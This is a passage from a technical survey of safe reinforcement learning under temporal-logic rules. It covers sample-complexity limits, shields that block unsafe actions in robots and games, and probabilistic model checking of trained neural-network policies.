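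The second example is a robot on a 10-by-10 grid with four kinds of ground. It reaches the intended cell with a probability between 0.9 and 0.95 on pavement and between 0.75 and 0.8 on sand, with grass and gravel in between. When it misses, it lands in a cell next to the intended one. It must repeatedly visit three cells in order and never enter an unsafe cell. With a total tolerance of 0.01, δ = 0.05 and T = 50, the algorithm finished after 155,089 steps and about 27 minutes of computing. It replanned four times, once for each kind of ground, and the final policy was optimal.

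### Breaking the rule to learn it

The guarantee covers only the policy that the algorithm returns at the end. It doesn't limit how often the robot breaks the rule before then, and the algorithm encourages the robot to break it. As Fu and Topcu wrote it, the algorithm stops only when every state is known, including the forbidden ones. Until a forbidden state is known, the planner treats entering it as a success.

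A designer could exempt the forbidden cells, since what happens after a violation no longer matters, but the robot must still try risky actions in the cells next to them. To estimate the wet-room robot's slip probability of 0.1 to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, it must take about 3,500 steps on the wet floor. About 350 of those steps will put the wet robot on the carpet. This is harmless in a simulator, but then the robot learns the simulator's probabilities, which may differ from the building's.

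Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, also accept violations during learning. They convert the automaton into rewards so that a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can look for the policy. They assign positive rewards to states of the product that the run should visit infinitely often and negative rewards to those it should visit only finitely often. When the robot breaks a safety rule, the automaton gets stuck in its bad state, where the robot could never receive another positive reward, so the program resets the automaton and learning continues.

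Sadigh and colleagues prove that if some policy satisfies the specification with probability 1, then maximising the reward finds such a policy, provided the penalty is large enough and the discount factor is close enough to 1. The required values depend on the transition probabilities, which are unknown. They also acknowledge that online learning has no firm guarantee of reaching the optimal policy.

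In one example from Sadigh and colleagues, a robot on a 5 by 5 grid took random actions while learning to visit two regions repeatedly and avoid a third. Their other example is a simulated pair of road junctions, with 11,840 states in the product. The controller started with a policy from an approximate traffic model, improved it by learning on the true one, and then often satisfied the specification. The specification also requires one of the signals to stay red for at least 45 seconds each time it changes from green. Pedestrians may need that long to cross safely, so breaking the rule could injure somebody, although Sadigh and colleagues consider a poor traffic controller rarely serious because it only causes delay and congestion. The 45-second rule depends only on the controller's own switching, so a designer could enforce it from the start, for instance with a shield.

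### A danger too rare to observe

The number of samples a robot needs may depend on the probabilities it is trying to learn. Suppose a robot has two chargers and must never start a fire. One charger is safe, but the other starts a fire with probability p each time it is used, and the robot doesn't know which is which. The model has only two states, "intact" and "burnt", and the robot uses one charger in every step.

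If p is one in a million, a thousand test charges will almost certainly pass without a fire, so the robot can only guess. A correct guess gives the best possible policy, which keeps the building safe forever. A wrong guess gives the worst policy. The probability of surviving n charges is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which tends to zero, so the building eventually burns down with probability 1.

More tests help only if the robot knows how many it needs. The probability of seeing no fire in N tests is at least (1 − p)^N, and without a fire the robot guesses wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases. To keep the probability of failure below δ, it therefore needs

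N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, this is about 2,300 tests if p is one in a thousand and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Any number of tests the designer fixes in advance is too few if p is small enough.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, derived this bound from a similar three-state example and then extended the result to all LTL formulas. They proved that a formula has a PAC learning algorithm that works in every finite MDP, with a number of samples polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, if and only if it is *finitary*. A formula is finitary if, for some fixed H, the first H steps of a run always decide whether the run satisfies it. "Stay off the carpet for the next 100 steps" is finitary, but the carpet rule itself is not, because a run that has obeyed it for a million steps may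 still break it.

The theorem also covers a learner with a simulator that can sample any action in any state, so the obstacle is not that some states are hard to reach.

A limit on time removes the problem because a danger is then either frequent enough to observe or too rare to matter. Suppose the robot will charge only 1,000 times, and a fire risk of 0.01 over that period is acceptable. If p is below 0.00001, the total risk is below 0.01. If p is higher, 300,000 tests would reveal the fault with a probability of at least 95%, though a fire during testing may destroy the building.

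Yang and colleagues tested several existing reinforcement-learning algorithms for LTL on their example, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) had introduced one of them and proved that it converges to a policy with the highest possible satisfaction probability. This algorithm learned the right policy for each p, but the number of samples it needed to succeed nine times out of ten rose sharply as p fell. Since p is unknown in practice, a user cannot tell whether the algorithm has run long enough.

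### Why Fu and Topcu's theorem is still possible

Fu and Topcu's theorem covers all LTL formulas, but it requires the horizon T to be given. Yang and colleagues cite this requirement to explain why the theorem does not contradict their own result. A robot in an unknown environment would not normally know T, and supplying it rules out some environments.

In the three-state example, the robot has to reach a certain state, and the right action takes it there with probability p per step. If the designer promises that the best policy gets there within 15 steps with probability at least 0.99, then (1 − p)¹⁵ is at most 0.01, so p is at least 0.26 and the robot will soon see the transition.

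The charger example shows that the horizon alone is not enough for a safety rule. The best policy uses the sound charger and is safe from the first step, so even T = 1 is long enough, but this does not indicate how rarely the other charger catches fire. The robot lacks a list of the possible transitions. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) describes Fu and Topcu's method as requiring this list.

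Fu and Topcu's algorithm does not take the list of possible transitions as an input. They argue that the robot has identified all of them by the time every state is known, and their bound on the effect of estimation errors relies on this. But if a transition has never occurred, its estimated probability and variance are both 0, and a variance of 0 passes the test for a known state. The robot could not tell a faulty charger that has not yet caught fire from a sound one. The designer therefore has to supply the list, or something that lets the robot work it out.

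With the list, the robot can choose a charger without testing any, since only one charger has a transition to "burnt". Samples are still useful when every action carries some risk and the robot has to find the least risky one.

### A lower bound on the probabilities

A common substitute for the list is a lower bound p_min on the probability of every possible transition. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) uses the fact that the probability of not seeing a possible transition in y tries is at most (1 − p_min)^y. For p_min = 0.001, about 3,000 uses of a charger without a fire are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that it can't start one.

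The number of tests each action needs grows slowly with the number of transitions being checked. To rule out 1,000 unseen transitions with the same overall confidence, the robot has to try each of the actions concerned about 9,900 times, little more than three times as often as for one transition. Lowering p_min adds far more tests. With p_min at one in a million, a single charger needs 3 million tests.

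Tomáš Brázdil and colleagues used such a bound in 2014 for a PAC algorithm that maximises the probability of reaching a target. In 2019, Pranav Ashok, Jan Křetínský and Maximilian Weininger used it for a method that can stop at any time and report how far its policy may be from the optimum. If the robot has learned too little, the reported error may be as large as 1, which is useless because it would be correct for any policy.

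The bound must come from a source other than the samples, because it covers events that may never have occurred. A manufacturer may be able to derive it from a component's design. The stated confidence is correct only if the bound is.

Other researchers give up the deadline instead of assuming a bound. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* aims for policies that become optimal in the limit. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) proposes a more general product MDP with flexible rewards and discounting, and reports faster learning on several common test environments. Such improvements can save many samples in typical environments, but by Yang and colleagues' theorem they cannot guarantee that a given number of samples is enough in every environment.

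### Checking a finished policy from samples

Checking a given policy is no easier than learning a good one, for the same reason as before. If the robot always uses the same charger, no number of uneventful charges can rule out a sufficiently rare fault in that charger.

In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) prove a result of this kind for a liveness specification, which requires the policy to reach a target with probability 1. They ask whether an algorithm can learn a certificate, called a *ranking supermartingale*, from samples. A ranking supermartingale assigns each state a non-negative number that falls, on average, by at least some fixed positive amount in each step until the run reaches the target. Since the number cannot fall below zero, the run reaches the target with probability 1.

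The expected number of steps to the target is such a certificate. For the wet-room robot, with the carpet as the target, it is 1.56 from the hall, 2.8 from the wet room, 1 from the dryer and 0 on the carpet. From the wet room, the expected number remaining after one step is 0.5 · 2.8 + 0.4 · 1 + 0.1 · 0 = 1.8, exactly 1 less than 2.8.

In the counterexample, the only way to reach the target is a transition with an arbitrarily small probability. Until the algorithm has seen that transition, its samples look the same as samples from an MDP where the target can't be reached and no certificate exists. So no number of samples that depends only on δ and the size of the MDP is enough to learn a certificate or to verify a given one.

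Learning becomes possible when p_min is known. The algorithm estimates the transition probabilities, computes the expected number of steps in the estimated model, and uses these numbers as a certificate for the true MDP. The certificate can remain valid even if the estimates are slightly wrong. If the robot in fact stays in the wet room with probability 0.6 and reaches the dryer with probability 0.3, the average after one step is 1.98. This is still a decrease of 0.82, so the certificate remains valid. Akshay and colleagues prove how accurate the estimates must be to guarantee a valid certificate. In their experiments, certificates often remained valid even when the estimates were less accurate than the theorem requires.

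### Unknown disturbances

Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, assume more about the system, namely that its exact equations of motion are known and only the distribution of the random disturbances, such as gusts of wind, is not. Their guarantee is also weaker because it covers only a fixed number of steps k, which they justify by arguing that most real systems operate for a limited time. If the procedure accepts, then with confidence at least 1 − δ, the probability of staying in the safe set for k steps is at least 1 − ε.

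One version of the method looks for a function h that is at most 0 outside the safe set. From any state x in the safe set, a disturbance must take the system to a state where h is at least γh(x), for a fixed γ between 0 and 1. A system that starts where h is positive then stays where h is positive, and is therefore safe. There may be no function that meets this condition for every conceivable disturbance, so the method requires it only for the disturbances in the sample. Results from statistical learning theory then bound the probability that a new disturbance violates the condition. The bound requires a larger sample when h has more adjustable coefficients, because a flexible function can satisfy the condition on the sample but violate it on new disturbances.

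Because the equations are known, an engineer can collect the samples without putting the robot at risk. For a drone, wind measurements from a mast are enough, since the engineer can calculate the effect of a gust. The samples must be independent and come from the same distribution as the disturbances during operation, so a guarantee based on measurements from a calm summer does not apply to a flight in a winter storm.

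## Shields that correct a learning agent, from 2017

Fu and Topcu's algorithm and the reward method of Sadigh and colleagues both let a robot break its rule while it learns, which is unacceptable if people walk around the building during training. A shield prevents such violations from the first step of training. An algorithm computes the shield in advance from a safety automaton and a model.

Checking and synthesis both prove something about one policy, and the proof no longer applies once further training changes that policy. A proof about a shield has to hold for every policy the shield might be used with, including a random or reckless one, but it doesn't depend on how the policy works. A large neural network is therefore no harder to shield than a lookup table. Ramadge and Wonham's supervisors had already disabled events in a similar way. Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed shields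 for reactive systems in 2015, and Alshiekh and colleagues adapted them to reinforcement learning in 2017.

### A game built from two automata

The construction starts from a safety automaton that reads pairs of a label and an action, so rules can also refer to what the agent does. It also needs an abstraction of the MDP, which Alshiekh and colleagues write as a second automaton that reads the same pairs. This second automaton enters its own error state when it reads a sequence that the engineers believe cannot happen, such as a water level that rises while the inflow valve is shut. Like any cautious abstraction, it needs no probabilities but must allow everything the real MDP can do.

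Each state of the game is a pair (q, m), where q is a state of the safety automaton and m is a state of the abstraction. In each round, the environment picks a label, the controller picks an action, and both automata move. A pair is safe if q is not the bad state or if m is the abstraction's error state. The deletion algorithm for safety games then finds the winning region W. During a run, the shield tracks the current pair and allows an action only if the next pair lies in W.

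### The water tank

In the main example from Alshiekh and colleagues, an agent learns to cheaply run the 100-litre hot-water tank used earlier to illustrate abstractions. The tank must neither run dry nor overflow, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The safety automaton divides the water level into only three ranges, which are below 1 litre, 1 to 99 litres, and above 99 litres. The lowest and highest ranges count as violations.

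With an outflow of up to 1 litre per second and an inflow of 1 to 2 through the open valve, the level changes each second by −1 to 0 litres when the valve is shut and by 0 to +2 litres when it is open. The worst cases give the limits:

| Decision | Worst case | Condition | Allowed when the level is |
|---|---|---|---|
| open the valve | +2 for three seconds | level + 6 ≤ 99 | at most 93 |
| shut the valve | −1 for three seconds | level − 3 ≥ 1 | at least 4 |
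| leave it open for another second | +2 once | level + 2 ≤ 99 | at most 97 |
| leave it shut for another second | −1 once | level − 1 ≥ 1 | at least 2 |

The behaviour that Alshiekh and colleagues report follows from the first two rows. Their shield never lets the agent open the valve when the water level is above 93, and when the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the level reaches 4. The last two rows apply once the valve has kept its setting for three seconds. A valve that is already shut may therefore stay shut at level 3, but the agent may not shut an open valve at that level. Without the three-second rule, the agent could open the valve at any level up to 97.

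The abstraction divides the tank into 100 one-litre steps, and the safety automaton needs six states to track the valve's setting and how long ago it changed. This gives 600 pairs. Adding one state for all violations and one for all errors of the abstraction brings the game to 602 states, most of which are winning.

### Before or after the agent

The 2017 version of the paper describes two places for the shield. A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before the agent picks one. The agent in effect faces an ordinary MDP in which some states offer fewer actions.

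A *post-posed* shield acts after the agent has chosen an action. It passes a safe action on to the environment and replaces an unsafe one with a safe alternative. This also works for a finished policy that cannot take a list of permitted actions as input, and the agent needs no information about the shield. The agent can influence the replacement by submitting a ranking of actions instead of a single action. The shield then executes the first safe action in the ranking and chooses one itself only if every ranked action is unsafe.

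At level 95 with the valve shut, for example, a preemptive shield would offer the agent only "stay shut". If the agent chose "open", a post-posed shield would change it to "stay shut".

### Correctness and minimum interference

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of their shields. *Correctness* means that no run of the agent, the shield and the environment together breaks the rule. Each run starts in the winning region, where the shield always has a safe action, and stays there as long as the environment behaves as the abstraction allows.

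*Minimum interference* means that the shield blocks an action only if it has to. The shield may still block an action that is harmless in the real MDP. By the construction of the game, the environment could respond to that action with a sequence of labels that the abstraction allows but that breaks the rule. In an MDP that picks labels at random in every step from all those the abstraction allows, an agent that took the blocked action would break the rule with positive probability whatever it did next, because a violation takes only finitely many steps. This MDP fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, so the shield cannot rule it out and has to block the action.

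The shield is thus the least restrictive one for the given abstraction, but a better abstraction may allow a less restrictive shield. If the outflow in fact never exceeded half a litre per second, shutting the valve at level 3 would be harmless, since the level could drop only to 1.5. A shield built for outflows of up to 1 litre per second would still block that action.

### Behaviour outside the abstraction

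In the game, the controller wins as soon as the abstraction enters its error state. Otherwise the environment could win from anywhere by doing something the abstraction treats as impossible, such as flooding a tank whose valve is shut, and no shield would exist. But this rule has an awkward consequence when such an event does happen.

Suppose a worn valve lets in 3 litres per second. The shield allows the agent to open it at level 93, and a second later the level is 96. The abstraction permits at most 95, so it enters its error state. From then on, every action leads to a state that counts as won in the game, so the shield blocks nothing and the agent may leave the valve open until the tank overflows.

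The correctness proof has the same gap. It shows that the safety automaton cannot enter its bad state unless the abstraction has entered its error state, so it gives no guarantee once the abstraction turns out to be wrong. Engineers could use the error state as an alarm and switch to a fallback controller when the abstraction enters it. The alarm might still come too late, because the event that contradicts the abstraction can itself be the safety violation.

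### Learning behind a shield

When a post-posed shield replaces an unsafe action, the learning algorithm can assign the original action either a penalty or the reward that the replacement earned. A penalty discourages the agent from choosing the action again but does not guarantee that the final policy avoids it. If the action receives the replacement's reward, the agent does not learn to avoid it. The shield has to stay active after training in both cases, because the policy may still choose unsafe actions.

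Alshiekh and colleagues also show that a shield does not stop a learning algorithm from converging. The shield and the environment together form another MDP, so an algorithm that converges on every MDP converges on this one. The argument requires the agent to see the shield's state as well as the environment's, unless the current label already determines which actions are safe. If the shield picks its replacements at random, the probabilities must also stay fixed over time. The resulting policy is optimal only among those that the shield permits.

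The two versions of the paper report six experiments, all in simulation:

| Task | Time to compute the shield | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| 9×9 grid with walls and bombs | 2 s | no negative rewards, faster learning |
| 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | 0.6 s | optimal path in one of four set-ups |
| car on a 480×480-pixel track | 2 s | no crashes, faster learning |
| submarine game *Seaquest* | not given | no violations, about the same score |
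| water tank | under 1 s | same optimum, reached much sooner |
| *Pac-Man*, 18×5 grid, one ghost | under 7 s | cleared the maze from the first episode |

In the 9×9 grid, the robot may cross a bomb but must not stay on it for more than two consecutive steps, so a list of forbidden cells is not enough to express the rule. Alshiekh and colleagues also tried a large penalty for violations instead of a shield in this grid. The agent trained this way never reached the highest score, while the shielded agent and an unshielded agent with an ordinary penalty both did.

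In the 15×9 grid, the only agent to find the optimal path submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty when the shield corrected it. Agents that submitted one action, or that received penalties, learned worse paths. Rankings probably help because the agent can learn about up to four actions from one correction.

The car moves 3 pixels per step and can turn by at most 7.5 degrees. Its shield uses only information about which sides of the car are within 60 pixels of a wall, not the car's exact position. Without the shield, the neural network agent was still crashing at the end of training.

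In *Seaquest*, the submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, but must not surface with plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers. The agent received only images of the screen, while the shield read the depth, the oxygen and the number of divers from the simulator. A shield on a real submarine would have to get these values from sensors. In the grid worlds, the abstraction was exact. The experiments show that shields need not slow down learning and often speed it up, but they don't test what happens when the abstraction or the shield's input is wrong.

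### When some risk is unavoidable

A shield that tolerates no risk is of little use to the wet-room robot. If the robot has to leave the hall, no such shield exists, and if it is allowed to wait there, the shield makes it wait forever.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore allow some risk. A model checker computes the risk r(s, a) of each action a in each state s, assuming that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. A *δ-shield*, for a number δ between 0 and 1, allows the action if

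δ · r(s, a) ≤ min r(s, a′),

where the minimum is over all actions a′ available in s. With δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows everything. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. The safest action always remains available, so the agent never gets stuck. If it stops making progress on its task, the program can lower δ for a while without any new model checking.

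The shield needs a model of the other agents' movements, which Jansen and colleagues estimate by observing them in small training environments. For *Pac-Man*, the model leaves out the dots, since they do not affect whether a ghost catches the player. This reduces one example from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². The analysis also covers only the next ten steps, treats each ghost separately, and excludes ghosts that are too far away to matter, so the model checker works on many models of about a million states each. The ten-step limit also helps the shield distinguish good actions from bad ones, since over an infinite run the probability of a violation is often 1 whatever the agent does.

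The results over 300 training episodes were:

| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7 | 1 | 10 minutes | 4% | 84% |
| 17×6 | 2 | 18 minutes | 4% | 40% |
| 17×10 | 3 | 1 hour | 1% | 7% |
| 27×25 | 4 | 5.5 hours | 0% | 0% |

With three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead is not enough to keep the player from being surrounded. The shield still raised the average score in the largest maze from −129 to 340, because the player survived longer.

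In a second experiment, a fork-lift truck had to deliver packages without colliding with other trucks. The shield covered only some of the crossings, starting with those nearest the crowded exit. Without a shield, the truck completed 16% of its runs. It completed 31% with two crossings shielded, 59% with four and 71% with eight. Shielding more than eight made little further difference.

### Small risks that add up

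A δ-shield limits the risk of each action but not the risk of the whole run, because it calculates each action's risk assuming good behaviour later on and doesn't enforce that behaviour. For the wet-room robot, creeping once has a risk of 0.22, compared with 0.2 for the ordinary action. A shield with δ = 0.9 allows creeping, since 0.9 · 0.22 = 0.198 is less than 0.2. The same shield lets the robot creep at every later step too, and doing so raises the violation probability to 1/3.

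Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can make a violation likely. They suggest computing each action's risk assuming the agent makes the worst choices afterwards, and blocking every action whose risk exceeds a fixed limit. This would guarantee that the risk stays within the limit, but some states might have no permitted action, and the shield might be too strict to be useful.

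Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, give an example in which the right decision depends on the past. An agent chooses twice between a risky action, which fails with probability 0.1, and a harmless one. It must then take a last step that also fails with probability 0.1. The total violation probability must not exceed 0.2. It is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 if the agent takes one risky action, which is within the limit, but 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 if it takes both. A shield should therefore allow the second risky action only if the agent declined the first. A δ-shield cannot do this because its decisions depend only on the current state, and with δ = 0.5 it allows both.

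The ratio in the definition also causes a problem when the safest action has a risk of 0. The condition becomes δ · r(s, a) ≤ 0, so for any δ above 0 the δ-shield blocks every risky action, just like the original shield. This happened in all of Heck and colleagues' benchmarks, so they also tested an additive version that compares risks by their difference.

### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

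The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues are safe and never interfere with a policy that is already safe. Heck and colleagues use a tiny MDP to prove that no shield can have both properties when the rule permits a violation probability strictly between 0 and 1.

Put into the terms of the running example, a robot enters a building and ends up in the left or the right room with probability 0.5 each. In each room it can either stop, which is safe, or press a button, which breaks the rule for certain. The violation probability must be at most 0.5. Four policies are possible:

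| In the left room | In the right room | Violation probability | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop | stop | 0 | yes |
| press | stop | 0.5 | yes |
| stop | press | 0.5 | yes |
| press | press | 1 | no |

No shield can be safe for every policy and also leave all three acceptable policies unchanged. If a policy presses the button in both rooms, a safe shield has to block the button in at least one of them, or the violation probability would be 1. If it blocks the button in the left room, it also does so for the policy in the second row, because the two policies behave identically up to that point. If it blocks the button in the right room, it also does so for the policy in the third row, for the same reason. Both of those policies are acceptable, so the shield interferes with an acceptable policy in either case.

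A shield has difficulty enforcing a limit on the violation probability because that probability depends on everything the policy might do, and the shield observes only the current run. If a robot enters the left room, the shield can't observe what it would have done in the right one. This doesn't matter when the permitted probability is 0, because every possible run must then be safe on its own. A model checker avoids the problem by examining the whole policy, but it would have to repeat the check whenever the policy changed.

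The result does not depend on the limit of 0.5. For a limit of 0.1, suppose the robot breaks the rule immediately with probability 0.05, enters the two-room building with probability 0.1, and otherwise finishes safely. It then meets the limit exactly when its probability of breaking the rule once inside the building is at most 0.5, so the same argument applies.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

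A shield cannot observe what the policy would do in other runs, so it has to make an assumption. Heck and colleagues define an *optimistic* shield, which assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible wherever the current run did not go. The shield starts with a risk budget equal to the permitted violation probability minus the smallest achievable one. At each step, it subtracts the extra risk of the chosen action compared with the safest one, multiplied by the probability of having reached that point. If an action would exceed the remaining budget, the shield replaces it with a safest action.

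In the example with two risky actions, the budget is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The first risky action uses 0.19 − 0.1 = 0.09 of it. The agent survives that action with probability 0.9, so the second would use 0.9 · 0.09 = 0.081. The total of 0.171 exceeds the budget, so the shield correctly blocks the second action.

An optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, so by the impossibility result it cannot always be safe. In the two-room building, the budget is 0.5. Pressing the button in either room counts 0.5 · 1 = 0.5 against the budget, so the shield allows it in both, and the violation probability is 1. Heck and colleagues prove only a weaker form of safety, in which the choices seen along any one run are always compatible with some safe policy. In their conclusion, they nevertheless list optimistic shields among those that guarantee probabilistic safety.

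A *pessimistic* shield assumes the worst case for the runs it doesn't observe, so it permits a risky action only after the agent's earlier choices have lowered the worst-case risk enough. In the example with two risky actions, the worst-case risk is 0.271, and the agent must first lower it by at least 0.071. Choosing the harmless action at the start lowers it by 0.081, to 0.19, and the shield then permits the second risky action. This shield is safe for every policy. In the two-room building, however, it never lets the robot press the button, because it always assumes that the robot would have pressed it in the other room as well.

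A safe shield is *saturated* if allowing any additional policy would make it unsafe. Usually there are many saturated shields. In the two-room building, one permits the button only on the left and another only on the right. If the policy may choose at random, a third permits it with probability up to 0.7 on the left and 0.3 on the right, since 0.5 · 0.7 + 0.5 · 0.3 = 0.5. The best choice depends on what the agent needs to do. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield exists for every MDP and every limit, but they have no general algorithm for computing one.

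They approximate one from data instead. Their *offline* method starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then goes through a log of what the agent wanted to do. It permits each recorded choice if even the riskiest policy that the enlarged shield allows would stay within the limit. The result depends on the order of the log, because useless choices near the top can use up allowed risk that the agent needs for better ones later.

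An *online* version needs no log. It blocks a risky choice the first time the agent makes it and decides after the episode whether to permit it in future. The shield must not change during an episode. If it did, it could approve the button in whichever room the robot reached, left or right. Each approval would look safe by itself, but the violation probability would again be 1.

### The measured trade-offs

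Heck and colleagues compared the shields on a small corridor with slippery cells, a power-management problem and two drone-delivery tasks. Each shield had to control a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices, and one that acted at random. The table shows three of the 36 combinations. Each entry gives the violation probability and the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed:

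| Shield | Corridor, random agent, limit 0.1 | Smaller drone task, greedy agent, limit 0.2 | Larger drone task, greedy agent, limit 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.733, 100% | 0.240, 100% | 0.912, 100% |
| safest actions only | 0, 12% | 0, 21% | 0, 16% |
| additive δ-shield | 0, 12% | 0.240, 100% | 0.139, 92% |
| optimistic | 0.732, 100% | 0.242, 100% | 0.586, 97% |
| pessimistic | 0, 12% | 0, 21% | 0, 16% |
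| online | 0.098, 15% | 0.160, 54% | 0.197, 73% |
| offline | 0.100, 15% | 0.200, 66% | 0.200, 74% |
| offline, without memory | 0, 12% | 0.054, 24% | 0, 16% |

The pessimistic shield was no better than one that allows only the safest actions, and the optimistic shield barely intervened. The additive δ-shield often either didn't intervene or intervened too much. It worked well in the larger drone task, where it allowed more actions than the online and offline shields and still met the limit, but it had no guarantee of meeting it. The online and offline shields came close to the limit without exceeding it, and starting without data made the online shield only slightly worse.

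The last row shows the value of memory. A shield that uses only the current state needs less data and storage. In the power-management problem it sometimes allowed more than the other shields, but in most of the other cases it was much stricter.

The better shields also needed more time and memory. Including the simulator's running time, the online shield handled between 700 and 1,800 decisions per second, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the shield that allows only the safest actions. It used up to about 430 megabytes of additional memory, compared with about 10. In most cases, the offline shield was close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 recorded steps. The study measured how many choices each shield allowed, not how much reward the agents collected, so the table doesn't show how well the agents performed their tasks.

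These guarantees also require more knowledge than the original ones. The shield for the water tank needs only a cautious abstraction without probabilities, while Heck and colleagues assume the whole MDP is known exactly. They leave shields for simplified models to future work.

### Tools for building shields

Until recently, anyone who wanted to use a shield for probabilistic models had to do much of the programming themselves. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, give this as a main reason reinforcement learning researchers seldom use shields. They know of only one tool that computes shields for probabilistic environments, their own Tempest, which builds on the model checker Storm. Tempest users previously had to read a table of permitted actions from a file and connect it to their learning program by hand.

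The new Python library Tempestpy connects Tempest to Gymnasium, a standard interface between learning algorithms and simulated environments. The user supplies a model in the PRISM language, a safety property and a risk threshold. In one example, the property is the smallest probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps, and the threshold is 0.05. The library computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training starts. It can then place the shield before or after the agent. If every action in a state exceeds the threshold, a shield placed before the agent offers only the least risky ones.

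Tempestpy can also treat other agents as opponents in a game, so that the computed risks hold no matter how those agents behave. By default it uses sound algorithms, which avoid the errors that value iteration can make when it stops too early.

The threshold still applies to one action at a time. With a threshold of 0.25 and no step limit, the shield would let the wet-room robot creep at every step, just as the δ-shield does. A user who needs a limit on the whole run has to check it separately or use a shield that tracks the risk already taken.

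Writing the model remains the hardest part. To help beginners, Pranger and Könighofer provide a collection of small grid worlds with slippery floors and other moving agents. A program generates the PRISM models for these worlds. For any other environment, the user has to write both the model and a function that translates each of the agent's observations into a state of that model. A mistake in this function makes the shield apply the limits for the wrong state, even if the model and the computed risks are correct.

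## Checking trained neural network policies, from 2018

A shield must run for as long as the agent does. Engineers could do without one if they could prove that the trained policy is safe by itself, which is the original task of checking a finished policy. The method for small models still works when the policy is a neural network, but there may be too many states to list, and there are infinitely many if the network reads positions and speeds.

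### Building the model on demand

A program can often avoid listing every state by starting from the initial one. It computes the network's action there, adds only the states that this action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state. When it finds no more new states, it passes the resulting Markov chain to a model checker, which solves the usual equations. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool of the same name that connects trained networks to the model checker Storm in this way.

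A policy may visit only a tiny part of the model. If a building has thirty doors that only the robot can open or shut, a policy that uses three of them can produce at most eight of the roughly one billion combinations of open and shut doors. If people also open and shut the doors at random, every combination stays reachable whatever the policy does, so constructing states only as they are reached saves nothing.

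The program uses only the network's answers, so the number of neurons affects only the time each answer takes. A later paper with the same short title, *COOL-MC* (2026), checks a policy for managing stocks of blood platelets. The policy's network has three hidden layers of 256 neurons, and so more than 130,000 weights. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) also uses repeated checks to explain a policy. It removes the network's inputs one at a time and measures how much the patients' probability of survival in the model changes.

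The result is exact for the model, apart from small numerical errors, so a policy whose violation probability exceeds the permitted limit is unsafe in that model. However, the program has to visit every reachable state. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that a verifier that can only run an agent must check every reachable context. If it skips one, it can't distinguish a safe agent from one that does something forbidden in that context and behaves identically everywhere else.

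### Policies that choose at random

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms train a network to output a probability for each action instead of a single choice. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, extend the method to such policies. Their program follows every action with a positive probability and averages over the actions:

Pπ(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′).

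If the wet-room robot drives normally with probability 0.7 and creeps with probability 0.3, then at each step it slips with probability 0.7 · 0.1 + 0.3 · 0.05 = 0.085 and stays in the room with probability 0.605. Its violation probability from the wet room is 0.085/(1 − 0.605), or about 0.215, between the 0.2 for always driving normally and the 1/3 for always creeping.

The 2022 version of COOL-MC simplified such policies by always taking the most likely action, which would give 0.2 here. Gross and Spieker compared the two approaches on three small games. In Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road. In Crazy Climber, a player climbs a wall while objects fall. In Avoidance, an agent dodges two moving obstacles on a grid.

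| Probability computed | States, likeliest action only | States, random policy | States, full model | Result, likeliest action only | Result, random policy | Time, random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: reach the other side | 123 | 496 | 496 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 11 s |
| Crazy Climber: ever collide | 8,192 | 40,960 | 40,960 | 0 | 1 | 1,313 s |
| Avoidance: collide in under 100 steps | 625 | 15,625 | 15,625 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1,325 s |

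In Crazy Climber, the policy's most likely actions never cause a collision, but over an unlimited run its less likely actions eventually do. A collision probability of 0 is therefore badly wrong unless the engineer switches off the policy's randomness after training.

The random policies reached every state of the full model, probably because their networks give every action at least a tiny probability. Building the model on demand therefore left out some transitions but no states. It also took much longer, because the program had to query the network each time. Storm built and checked the full Crazy Climber model in 0.4 seconds, compared with 22 minutes for the policy. At that rate, about 0.03 seconds per state, a model with a million reachable states would take about nine hours.

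The method works for networks of any size, but it requires a policy without memory and a finite number of states and actions. A robot that steers by a video feed and remembers what it has seen meets neither condition.

### Checking single decisions

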